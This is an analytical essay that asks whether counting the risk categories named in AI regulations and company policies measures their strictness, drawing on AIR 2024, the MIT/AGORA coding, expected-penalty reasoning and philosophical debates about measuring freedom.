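# Does counting enumerated risk categories measure how strict an AI regulation is?

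## Lists of risks, general duties and the question of strictness

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and company policies that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments have produced a great deal of it since late 2022, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) came into wide use, and the companies that make these systems have added their own policies. People who compare these texts often begin by noting which dangers each one lists. Some then count the dangers, and can easily mistake a law with a long list for a strict one.

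Suppose two countries regulate chatbots. The first has a text that lists 31 risks, including "gender discrimination". The second has a single sentence requiring companies to take reasonable care that their products do not injure anyone. Both approaches have real counterparts. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national technical standard for generative AI services from the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 types of safety risk in an appendix, and reasonable care is the ordinary test of negligence in many legal systems. Counting categories gives the first country a score of 31 and the second a score of zero, or perhaps one if a general duty counts as a category. It is much less clear whether these scores have anything to do with which country is stricter, meaning which one constrains companies more.

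### Two ways of writing a regulation

An *enumerative regime* attaches obligations to a list of named risks, uses or systems. The European Union's AI Act works largely this way. As *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) lays out, Article 5 of the Act prohibits certain practices, Annex III lists high-risk categories, and Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, can see that Annex III lists employment and that it must therefore meet those requirements.

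The alternative is a *principle-based regime*, which states general duties or aims and leaves firms, regulators or courts to work out what they require in a given case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, be "safe and secure". In their account, the company first interprets the principle, and the regulator then judges, case by case and with considerable discretion, whether the company's behaviour is consistent with it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international technical standard for managing AI inside an organisation, comes close to this model. It requires an impact assessment but has no list of risk categories, so an evaluator who wants to test a system has to get a list from elsewhere.

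Whether a law lists risks or imposes general duties does not by itself determine how precise it is. Schuett and colleagues are concerned with how specific a requirement is. A limit of 70 miles per hour lets drivers know in advance what they may do, whereas "drive at a reasonable speed" does not. Specificity does not depend on the length of a list, since a law could list forty uses of AI and require only "appropriate" measures for each, while a speed limit is exact without listing anything.

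Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum, on which different requirements in the same regime can sit at different points, and they call hybrids "much more common" in practice than pure examples of either approach. The AI law that Colorado passed in May 2024 combined a list with a general duty. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it applied to AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about education, employment, financial services, healthcare, housing, insurance and other high-impact matters, and it required developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Someone counting the law's risk categories would therefore get one by counting harms but at least six by counting areas of use.

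The Colorado law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that applies from January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

### Binding law, guidance and company policy

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which is binding, from soft law, which is not. Someone who breaks hard law may face a fine or an order to stop. Soft law includes national strategies, voluntary guidelines and international declarations. In everyday use, "AI regulation" covers both, and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a comparison of AI laws in five jurisdictions, describes this as a source of confusion. It contrasts the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", a 2023 policy without binding requirements, with the EU's AI Act, which carries financial penalties. Citizens who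 mistake soft law for hard law may believe that stricter rules protect them than actually do, and trust AI products more as a result.

A count of the topics a jurisdiction covers does not show whether its rules are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records each jurisdiction's most legally forceful instrument in four areas of governance, including systemic risk assessment and serious incident reporting. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide instruments in all four areas but no hard law in any of them. Only the EU has binding economy-wide law in all four. Chile and Nigeria have only proposals. A count of areas covered would give Japan, Kenya and the EU the same score.

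Guidance is official text on how to behave or how to comply. It often has no legal force of its own, but a regulator may rely on it when deciding whether a company has done enough. Readers can't always tell from the wording how much it matters in practice. For instance, the Chinese appendix of 31 risks is labelled "for reference", but the body of the same document uses those risks to define what share of a model's output must be acceptable.

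An *acceptable use policy* is a set of contractual terms that constrains a company's users, whereas a law constrains the company itself. Google's policy for its Gemma models, for example, forbids people to use them for practising a profession without a licence. The company can rewrite these terms. It may also have no practical way to enforce them, since anyone can download an open model such as Gemma and run it on their own machines, outside any platform the developer controls. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the source of these points, nonetheless places 16 company policies and eight government policies in one common scheme. Its researchers chose acceptable use policies because they wanted prohibitions with some legal effect, which they thought the closest match to binding prohibitions in public law. That choice is sensible for comparing vocabulary, but it does not make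 a contract equivalent to a statute.

Not every passage in a binding law is itself binding. EU legislation opens with *recitals*, numbered paragraphs that explain why the legislature acted, followed by articles that contain the obligations. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* tells drafters of EU legislation to keep normative provisions out of the recitals and to use non-mandatory language there. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005), a customs office wanted a German exporter to repay a refund on exported cheese because the cheese was for processing. A recital in one of the regulations linked the level of refunds to cheese for direct consumption. The European Court of Justice ruled that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the provisions themselves. Recitals still help courts and officials understand an unclear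 article, but they do not create a duty on their own.

Someone who counts risks therefore has to decide whether a risk that appears only in a recital counts, and the decision can move the total a long way. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* finds 23 categories of risk in EU law when recitals are included, and 7 when it keeps only those that come with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. (Recitals do not account for the whole gap. The 23 also take in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the 7 leave it out.)

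### Harms, uses and tiers

Counting risks requires a *taxonomy*, a scheme that sorts risks into categories, usually on several levels from broad to narrow. The main purpose of a taxonomy is to help people talk about the same thing. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification that has become a common reference in this field, describes its purpose as giving policymakers and researchers shared terms. It has seven broad domains, such as "privacy and security", and 24 narrower categories within them.

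Other schemes divide risks much more finely. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* presents a taxonomy with four levels, which contain 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The second-level category "Operational Misuses" includes a third-level category for advice in heavily regulized industries, which is divided into legal, medical and financial advice. The researchers also added entries there for accounting and government services because Google's Gemma policy mentions them. A clause that forbids unqualified professional advice can therefore count as one category or several, depending on the level used. A scheme's *granularity* is how finely it divides its subject.

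The word "category" also covers at least three different things. A *category of harm* is a type of harm that a system causes, such as discrimination, a privacy breach or an injury. A *category of use* is a setting or purpose for which people use the system, such as hiring or border control. A *tier* is a legal class that lawmakers create in order to attach consequences to it. The AI Act has four, commonly known as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. If a program that ranks job applicants puts women lower than equally qualified men, the harm is gender discrimination, the use is hiring, and the tier under the AI Act is high risk. A careless count could include this program three times, even though it has only one defect.

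Published lists combine these kinds. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing the filters that block unsafe requests to AI models, divides the AI Act into 27 risk categories and the GDPR into 16. The 27 include both prohibited practices, such as real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and areas of application, such as education and employment. The Act bans the practices but lets companies use AI in education if they meet its conditions. Combining the two hardly matters for writing test questions, since a tester wants variety, but it matters more if someone treats the 27 as a measure of how much the Act regulates. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, also mixes kinds. Its 12 categories include harmful bias, which is a harm, and "value chain and component integration", which describes how companies assemble products from other companies' parts.

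*Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the AI Act, notes that tiers are the only one of the three that directly sets legal duties, and that a system can be high-risk and limited-risk at once. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would plausibly be both, with one set of duties because it takes part in hiring and another because it talks to people who ought to know that it is a machine. Adding up tiers therefore does not give the number of systems or harms.

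### From a list to a ranking

Several groups have good reasons to want such comparisons. Legislators look for gaps, and might want to know, for example, that none of the company policies examined in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* dealt with the disempowerment of workers, although the US executive order on AI of October 2023 (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) did. A company that operates in several countries needs to see which risks it must address everywhere and which it must address in only one market. Researchers use the categories to build safety tests or to study how governments respond to a new technology. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* adds trade unions and civil society organisations, which need to understand what the laws contain in order to take part in lawmaking.

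Most of these purposes need only the list. A ranking by strictness needs an inference, which goes like this:

1. Readers can code documents for the risks they name, marking each category in a taxonomy as present or absent, or grading how fully a document treats it.
2. They can add up the codes to get a total for each document.
3. A higher total means a stricter regime.

Coding can be done on a large scale. A project at MIT graded more than a thousand AI governance documents from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 categories in the risk repository. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a document is rated as having good coverage of a risk only if it refers to the risk clearly and spends several sentences on it. *Regulating AI* (2026), which applied the same 24 categories to reports on AI from US state committees, counted any mention, however brief. A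 report with one passing reference to misinformation would therefore count in *Regulating AI* but fall short of good coverage in the MIT project. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, put off any comparison with existing taxonomies, on the grounds that the choice of taxonomy, and of the level at which to match entries, would be arbitrary until somebody had worked out which sources of risk the Act requires companies to deal with.

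Counting categories treats them as equally important. In the 45-category version of the AIR taxonomy, "offensive language" and "child sexual abuse" are each one category, so mentioning either adds the same amount to a policy's total.

The key step in the argument is inferring a stricter regime from a higher total, and writers tend to make it in passing. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* comes close to doing so when it describes China's approach as "more detailed and strict, as reflected in the specific wording" that its researchers matched to their narrowest categories. The paper also mentions that China requires generative AI services to obtain a licence, which is a different kind of evidence of strictness. It warns that wide coverage in a company's policy does not show how hard the company works to reduce the risks, and that more coverage is not always good, because some of the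 Chinese categories amount to censorship.

In July 2026, the EU adopted a regulation amending the AI Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the amendment adds two prohibited practices to Article 5, concerning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions apply from December 2, 2026. The amendment also postpones the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to December 2, 2027. Anyone who codes the Act before and after the change will record a longer list of prohibitions, even though a company that sells hiring software in Europe will have more time before the high-risk rules apply to it.

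## How researchers count the risks that laws and policies name

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* dates from June 2024, before the EU's AI Act entered into force and while the American executive order on AI still stood, so its figures describe policy at that time. The researchers wanted to give people who test generative AI for safety a common vocabulary, which they drew from 24 government and company documents. They read every line themselves, without using language models, because a model might invent categories.

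### From 24 documents to 314 categories

The eight government policies are the EU's GDPR and AI Act, the October 2023 US executive order, and five Chinese texts on recommendation algorithms, ethics reviews, deepfakes and generative AI. The researchers looked for policies with at least some binding restrictions on generative AI models, although they describe the American order's requirements as largely voluntary.

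The researchers chose the sixteen company policies, which come from nine developers, because they specify risks in detail. They left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI, whose policies they considered too general to add new categories. That is reasonable for building a vocabulary of risks, but it makes the sample a poor test of whether longer lists go with stricter policies, because it removes the companies that could have shown whether a short, general policy can be strict. The researchers also excluded documents such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the decision to release a model to its capabilities in areas like biological and cyber risk. Those documents may constrain a company a good deal, but they don't list what its customers must not do.

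The researchers extracted four risk categories from one sentence in the executive order, which says in part that AI should not undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruptions to the labour force. Each of these harms became a category at the narrowest level of the taxonomy. The researchers grouped the four under "displacing/disempowering workers", placed that group under "economic harm", and placed economic harm under "societal risks", together with political uses, deception, manipulation and defamation. They repeated this process for all 24 documents to produce the full taxonomy.

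The researchers created some of the 314 narrowest categories by combining terms from different places, rather than taking them directly from a document. For discrimination, they found 20 protected characteristics, including race, pregnancy status and occupation, and paired each one with every type of discriminatory activity, which gave 60 categories. For privacy, they paired types of violation with types of sensitive data, which gave another 72. Together, these two topics supply 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%.

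Other entries are extremely broad. One of the 45 third-level categories is "Other unlawful/criminal activities". A *catch-all clause* (a general provision that covers cases a list does not name) might forbid any illegal use of a model, and it would fit into this one category however much conduct it covered.

The researchers compared governments at the third level, since laws are often less detailed than company policies. Their figure captions give 23 categories for the EU, 23 for China and 20 for the United States, though the main text gives 16 for the United States. China's total combines five documents, but its interim measures on generative AI alone cover 20 categories, the same number the caption gives for the single American order.

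### Inferring strictness and gaps

The EU and China tie at 23 in the headline count, so that count cannot be why *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* calls China's approach strict as well as detailed. The paper bases that judgment on narrow fourth-level categories, such as the violation of image rights, which are evidence only of detail. The requirements in the Chinese rules are better evidence of strictness. Besides the licence, the rules require adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and set minimum requirements for the test data and acceptable levels of risk for deployment. A licensing requirement would be just as strict if the rules named ten risks instead of thirty-one.

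The researchers also draw conclusions from missing categories. They found that the company policies, taken together, name more risks than the government policies. They conclude that governments may have room to add requirements without further burdening some companies, and that "a lack of specificity in AI regulation may create gaps in enforcement". Elsewhere they say their comparison identifies areas where company policies are "more stringent or advanced than regulations".

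There are two problems with this. Sixteen documents chosen for their detail will tend to produce a longer combined list than eight documents chosen on other grounds. More importantly, a government doesn't need to mention fraud in an AI law to prohibit fraud committed with AI, because its criminal law already does. A company writing terms for its customers has no criminal code to rely on, so it has more reason to list the uses it forbids (or to forbid illegal uses in general, as Mistral does). A missing category is therefore a reason to check whether other laws cover the subject before calling it a gap in regulation.

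The researchers hedge these conclusions with "may". They caution that the range of risks a company's policy covers does not show its safety effort, and that more categories are not always better. Both caveats apply to governments too. They attribute DeepSeek's wide coverage partly to its being the only company in the sample that served the EU, the United States and China, which reflects where it sells rather than how careful it is. They also call the taxonomy a work in progress because many of the government policies had yet to take full effect.

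The taxonomy is still useful as a vocabulary for risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses it as the basis for a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. Fine distinctions help there because a model might refuse to produce one kind of harassment but produce another.

### A thousand documents and a language model

Reading every line by hand is feasible for 24 documents but slow for a thousand, so the larger project that the MIT AI Risk Initiative runs with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses a language model instead. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, technical standards and similar texts.

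*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how AGORA's own human annotators code its documents. They read each document in full and decide which of 77 codes apply. They consider only operative text, the part with practical effect, so a risk that appears only in a preamble should not count. The codes cover risks and harms, as well as the means a document uses and the incentives it gives people to comply, such as fines and subsidies. A second annotator then checks the work.

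Arnold and colleagues measured *reliability*, the degree to which independent measurements give the same result, by having two separate pairs of people code the same 21 documents. The pairs scored 0.83 overall on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. So people can agree fairly well on what a document mentions, though some concepts are much harder to code than others.

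That result does not carry over to the MIT project, which uses different categories and a different reader to assign them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) presented a pilot covering more than 950 AGORA documents. According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify the rest. CSET announced an expanded version covering more than 1,000 documents in its own *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026).

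On the project's three-point scale, a 1 means that the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means that it mentions the risk briefly but gives no specific measures against it. A 3, "good coverage", requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph. The scale therefore measures how fully a document addresses a risk, but not the legal force of its measures. A page of detailed voluntary advice could get a 3, while a one-sentence ban might well get a 2.

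The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its labelling model tends to find coverage of a risk where a text merely contains language about governance, and that the scores indicate broad patterns, not precise measurements. This error badly affected the category "governance failure", which means the risk that regulation and oversight will be inadequate. A law that sets up an oversight board does not necessarily discuss how oversight might fail. The *AI Governance Map* lists "governance failure" among the most covered risks but tells readers to disregard the finding, because the model does not interpret the category well enough. The Initiative uses spot checks to correct such mistakes and says a systematic validation study is still under way.

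Even if every label were correct, a count would still depend on what kinds of documents it includes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also had the model sort the documents into hard law, soft law and other, and it classified most as hard law. Of these, only 43% had been enacted, 46% were defunct, and the rest were proposals. "Hard law" here refers to the type of text, whether or not it was enacted, so a bill that died in committee can add as much to a count as a statute in force unless the user filters by legislative status.

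### The laws that the archive leaves out

AGORA includes documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive's official guide, this generally excludes laws of general applicability, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and tort law (the law under which people sue for injuries). For example, AGORA excludes the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes federal guidance on how that Act applies to racially discriminatory AI.

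The Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether or not they use software to do it. If an agency publishes guidance saying so, AGORA gains a document and its count for discrimination goes up, although Congress has created no new duty. Without the guidance, an employer whose software rejected applicants because of their race would still be liable, but the count would not change.

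The archive excludes general laws that bear on AI because, as the Emerging Technology Observatory says, they are a potentially unbounded set, and people can disagree about whether a particular law belongs in it. Nearly every law on contracts, negligence, fraud or product safety could apply to an AI system somewhere. The exclusion keeps the collection manageable, but it means that the dataset alone cannot replace careful analysis of the rules for a particular region or sector. It also affects countries unevenly, since one that relies on broad existing law will appear to regulate AI less than one that passes a special statute for each new use.

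Comparing countries is also difficult. AGORA is meant to include all federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted in the United States since 2020, but its collection of documents from US states and other countries is ad hoc. A low total for Brazil, for example, might only mean that nobody has collected the Brazilian documents yet.

The unit of counting is also unusual, because the archive's staff cut the AI parts out of large laws that deal mostly with other matters and enter them as separate documents. The annual US defence authorisation act, a very long law with a few AI provisions scattered through it, can therefore appear many times.

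### What 684 federal documents mention

The most detailed analysis of these scores covers only one country, which avoids the problem of uneven collection. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (September 2026) covers 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. It distinguishes breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, from depth, the share of those mentions that reach good coverage. The table shows seven of the 24 risks.

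| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
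| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Risks from interactions between several AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

The risks rank differently by breadth than by depth. Documents mention the security of AI systems almost nine times as often as toxic content, but the few that mention toxic content are about twice as likely to cover it in detail. No risk is covered in detail by even half of the documents that mention it, so a simple count of mentions consists mostly of brief ones. None of the documents mentions one further risk, the welfare and rights of AI systems.

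Some of the study's figures may be unreliable. "Governance failure" appears in 267 documents, with a depth of 40.1%. The coding rules tell the model not to count ordinary descriptions of governance structures, but it had misinterpreted this category before. The appendix also swaps the descriptions of fraud and cyberattacks, so it is hard to know which numbers belong to which risk.

The researchers then compare the documents with the views of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. They convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

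*gap = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector*

If experts give a sector the highest rating for some risk, and 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the gap is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. For each sector, the researchers square the 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. In another version, they make superficial coverage count for less by replacing the share with the square root of share × (0.1 + 0.9 × depth), where depth is the fraction of documents mentioning both the sector and the risk that give good coverage. If depth is 0.1 in the example, the gap grows from 0.70 to about 0.76.

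Finance and insurance has the largest gap when the researchers use breadth alone, and finance and health care have the two largest when they include depth. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. Both sectors are heavily regulated, as the researchers say, so a large gap doesn't show that American banks have few rules to follow. AGORA probably omits much of the law that applies to these sectors, perhaps because it leaves out general rules.

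The formula also makes most gaps positive, because experts tend to give medium to high ratings and it is hardly possible for every document on a risk to mention every sector. The researchers therefore tell readers to use the scores only to rank sectors, not to estimate how much regulation is missing.

The researchers counted proposals as well as enacted law, and gave a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action. They therefore call their subject "documentary attention". They write that a large gap does not automatically imply insufficient oversight and that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance. They consider two explanations for the brief treatment of most risks. Lawmakers may have wanted to keep the rules flexible, or they may have acknowledged problems without creating enforceable terms. The researchers say that length and specificity cannot establish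 which explanation is correct.

Their discussion is less careful in places. They write that some sectors do not receive "regulatory attention commensurate with their rated vulnerability", which sounds like a finding about regulation as a whole, although the data cover only documents specific to AI. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly suggests that legislators are willing to devote attention and resources to model safety rather than to "human centered risks", then adds that low coverage may simply reflect how new the subject is. The writers correct themselves in both cases, but it is evidently easy to move from counting mentions to judging regulation, even for people who have warned against it.

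### A scale that includes enforcement

Giving more points for enforceable provisions can bring a count closer to measuring strictness. Covi Franklin tried this in an April 2026 forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which scores 21 documents (laws, voluntary frameworks, company commitments and international declarations) against 29 risks. A document gets 0 for a risk it does not address, 1 for a mention without operative provisions, 2 for specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 for provisions backed by some means of enforcement, such as audits, penalties or licences.

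The average score over all 609 combinations of document and risk is 0.64 out of 3. Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight broad areas. At that level, 58% of the combinations score 0, 30% score 1, 10% score 2 and 2% score 3. Nearly all the 3s belong to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

Unlike the MIT scale, this one distinguishes a declaration that mentions a danger in its preamble from a law that fines people for causing it. Franklin also warns that a score of 3 reflects intent and does not show that a policy is good or effective. Still, the post treats low scores as evidence that AI governance is inadequate, a stronger conclusion than the 684-document study officially draws from its data.

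The scores also have problems. Franklin reports that no company document gets a 3 on any risk, but also that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy averages 2.3 on "alignment and control". On a four-point scale, an average above 2 requires at least one 3, so one of these statements must be wrong. Some of the 29 "risks" are really remedies, such as "crisis coordination mechanisms", so a document can score badly for failing to adopt a particular solution. A 3 requires only that the text provide for enforcement, not that any regulator has ever used the power.

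Averaging over 29 risks also has much the same problem as counting. A law that addresses only one risk, with an outright ban and heavy fines, scores 3 on that risk and 0 on the other 28, for an average of about 0.10. A declaration that mentions all 29 risks in its preamble but requires nothing averages 1.0. Franklin has published the individual scores and the passages behind them, so readers can check which provisions are enforceable without relying on the average.

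## What strictness consists of and what a count leaves out

A regulatory regime constrains conduct through several separate features, and a legislature can strengthen one while leaving the others alone or even weakening them. An average like Franklin's, however, represents strictness as a single quantity to which each risk contributes a share.

### The components of strictness

Suppose a legislature is worried about hiring software that discriminates against women. It could write any of the provisions below. Each names one category of harm, gender discrimination, so someone counting categories would give each a score of one.

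| Component | Milder provision | Stricter provision |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Applies only to the government's own hiring | Applies to every employer |
| Level of care demanded | Employers must test the software once | Employers must test it after every update and correct any bias they find |
| Legal force | Official recommendation | Statute |
| Size of sanction | Warning letter | Fine of 5% of annual turnover |
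| Probability of enforcement | Two inspectors answer complaints | Inspectors audit every large employer each year |
| Exceptions | Exempts firms with fewer than 500 employees | Exempts nobody |
| Effect on what people would otherwise do | Forbids software that rejects all women, which hardly any employer would buy | Forbids ranking methods that many employers use now |

A law can forbid something that nobody wants to do or that another law already forbids. If an AI law bans fraud committed with chatbots, a company that was already obeying the criminal code doesn't have to change anything. The new law may still matter by raising the penalty or giving a regulator the power to investigate, but those changes affect sanctions and enforcement and leave the set of permitted actions the same.

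The components also depend on each other. A large fine has little effect if nobody checks compliance, and annual audits add little if the law only requires companies to keep a file. So even someone who scored each component separately could not simply add the scores to measure strictness.

### Twenty small fines or one large one

Suppose, hypothetically, that law A lists twenty risks, and breaching any one of its provisions carries a 1% chance of a 1,000-euro fine. Law B contains a single duty, and breaching it carries a 10% chance of a one-million-euro fine. The *expected penalty* is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size, which is 10 euros per breach under law A and 100,000 euros under law B. A count of categories would rate A twenty times as strict as B, although a company that breached all twenty of A's provisions would expect to pay only 200 euros.

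It would be a mistake to replace the count with the expected penalty, though. Imagine a company that cares only about money. It will comply with a provision when complying is cheaper than the expected penalty, and otherwise it will take its chances. The provision therefore costs the company whichever amount is smaller:

*burden = the smaller of (cost of complying) and (probability of a fine × size of the fine)*

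A law with a much higher expected penalty can still require less of a company. Suppose it costs 500 euros to deal with each of the risks in law A, and the expected fine for ignoring the law is 200 euros. The company will ignore it and set aside 200 euros for fines. The expected penalty for breaching law B is 100,000 euros, so the company would spend up to that much to comply. But if B's only duty is to publish an email address for complaints, which costs 50 euros, then B costs the company 50 euros, against 200 for A.

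Coverage can change the comparison again, so anyone asking which law is stricter has to say for which companies. Suppose B's duty is demanding after all but applies only to the country's three makers of surgical robots, while A applies to 10,000 companies. If every company breached everything that applied to it, expected fines would total 2 million euros under A and 300,000 under B. Yet B is far stricter for a robot maker, while a shop with a chatbot has no duties under B and at least a small reason to be careful under A.

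Real companies also worry about their reputations, and many obey the law because it is the law. They can also reduce the risk of a fine gradually, by spending more on compliance. Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, build this into a simple economic model. They assume that a company's fine, if inspectors come, equals the amount the law requires divided by the number of compliance workers. The company then chooses the number of workers that minimises the sum of their wages and the expected fine, which works out as:

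*compliance workers = √(probability of inspection × amount required / wage)*

In this model, doubling the requirements has the same effect as doubling the chance of inspection. Either change makes the company hire about 41% more compliance workers. Someone who counts requirements would notice only the first change. The exact formula depends on the assumption about fines, but the general point that requirements and inspections work together does not.

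### Traffic lights and religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a similar problem about freedom in the essay "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979). He was criticising the view that freedom is just the absence of external obstacles, which suggests that a country's freedom could be measured by counting them. He compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had abolished religion. Tirana probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Traffic lights hold people up every day, whereas only a minority of Londoners practised a religion in public, most of them once a week. An apologist for Albania could therefore say that its government restricted fewer acts and that Albania was the freer country.

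Taylor regarded this as absurd. Religion is central to many people's lives, and crossing a junction without stopping is not, so fewer traffic lights don't make up for a ban on worship. To compare the freedom of two countries, people have to judge how significant each restriction is, which they can't learn from the count. Giving the ban a large weight, say that of a thousand traffic lights, may not fix the problem either, because most people would not change their minds about Albania on learning that London had installed another thousand lights.

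Some philosophers still think freedom can be measured. One of them, Ian Carter, objects in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) to weighting restrictions by their significance. He argues that if Albania's ban on religion counts for more because religion is valuable, then calling Albania less free only repeats that religious freedom is valuable. He thinks freedom also has value apart from the value of the particular things people do with it, and proposes measuring it by how much action is open to a person, including which actions the person can combine.

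A defender of this approach can reply that Albania's apologist has miscounted. A red light delays a driver for a minute and barely affects what else the driver can do that day. A ban on religion rules out a vast number of combinations of actions, such as holding a service and staying out of prison. To enforce it, a government also has to restrict meetings, publishing and teaching. So Albania may count as less free even without a judgment that religion matters more than traffic.

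I find this reply plausible for Albania, but it doesn't support counting categories. Taylor would ask how significant each restriction is, and Carter would ask how much action it prevents. We can't answer either question by counting the dangers that a law names. A law that names "unsafe medical advice" might require a one-line disclaimer or shut down every medical chatbot in the country.

### What would have to be true for a count to work

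Strictness is what social scientists call a *construct*, something that can't be observed directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to measure. In *Legal Construct Validation* (2006), Goldman proposes that legal scholars borrow psychologists' methods for testing construct validity. They would start with a theory about, say, constitutional rights and freedom, and derive several predictions about things they can observe, such as the share of newspaper articles that criticise the government. If the predictions failed, they would revise the theory.

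A measure can be reliable without being valid. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health-care programmes that offer extra help to the patients who need it most. Many of these programmes relied on software that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Hospitals can record costs accurately and consistently, but Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. Similarly, AGORA's annotators may agree about which risks a law mentions, but their agreement does not show how much the law constrains anyone.

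Jacobs and Wallach emphasise that validity is a matter of degree, so a count may be a good enough guide under some conditions. Let *N* be the number of restrictions in a law and *w* the average amount by which each one constrains conduct. If restrictions can be added up, the law's strictness is *N × w*. A law with twenty restrictions is then stricter than a law with one, unless the single restriction constrains conduct at least twenty times as much as the average restriction in the longer law. In the example above, it constrains conduct 10,000 times as much, measured by expected penalties.

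Counting categories can still rank regulations correctly when the categories differ in weight, as long as those differences are small compared with the differences in the count. That is hard to achieve when the counts are close. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives 23 categories for the EU and 20 for the United States, so the order would reverse if the average American category weighed just over 15% more than the average European one.

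The units also have to be comparable, and they are not if one drafter writes "discrimination" and another lists twenty kinds of it. The same problem arises when governments count legal requirements. *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting* (Jones and McLaughlin, 2022) gives the example of information that a business must submit four times a year, which Manitoba counts as four requirements and British Columbia counts as one.

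A count must also cover all the relevant law. When British Columbia made its inventory in 2001, 53% of its requirements were in guidance, forms and similar documents, 29% in regulations and 17% in legislation. A researcher who read only the legislation would have missed more than four fifths of them. A count based on AGORA would also miss the general laws that the archive excludes.

Finally, for a count to track strictness, the components of strictness would have to rise together. If governments that name many dangers also tended to impose heavy fines and inspect often, a long list would be a sign of a strict regime even though the list itself did little. Whether AI laws follow this pattern is an empirical question. Japan and Kenya match the EU in areas covered but not in hard law, which is evidence that legal force, at least, can differ between regimes that cover the same number of topics.

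### Counting "shall" and "must"

Outside AI, economists have counted legal text on a much larger scale. RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, measures US federal regulation by counting five expressions: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". In *RegData* (2014), Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin call each occurrence a restriction, and they found about 830,000 restrictions in the Code of Federal Regulations in 1997 and one million in 2012. To score an industry, they multiply the number of restrictions in each part of the code by a measure of how often that part uses words associated with the industry, then add up the results.

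Counting uses of "shall" is in one respect a better candidate for measuring strictness than counting risk categories, because "shall" usually means that somebody has to do something, whereas a law can name a risk without requiring anyone to address it.

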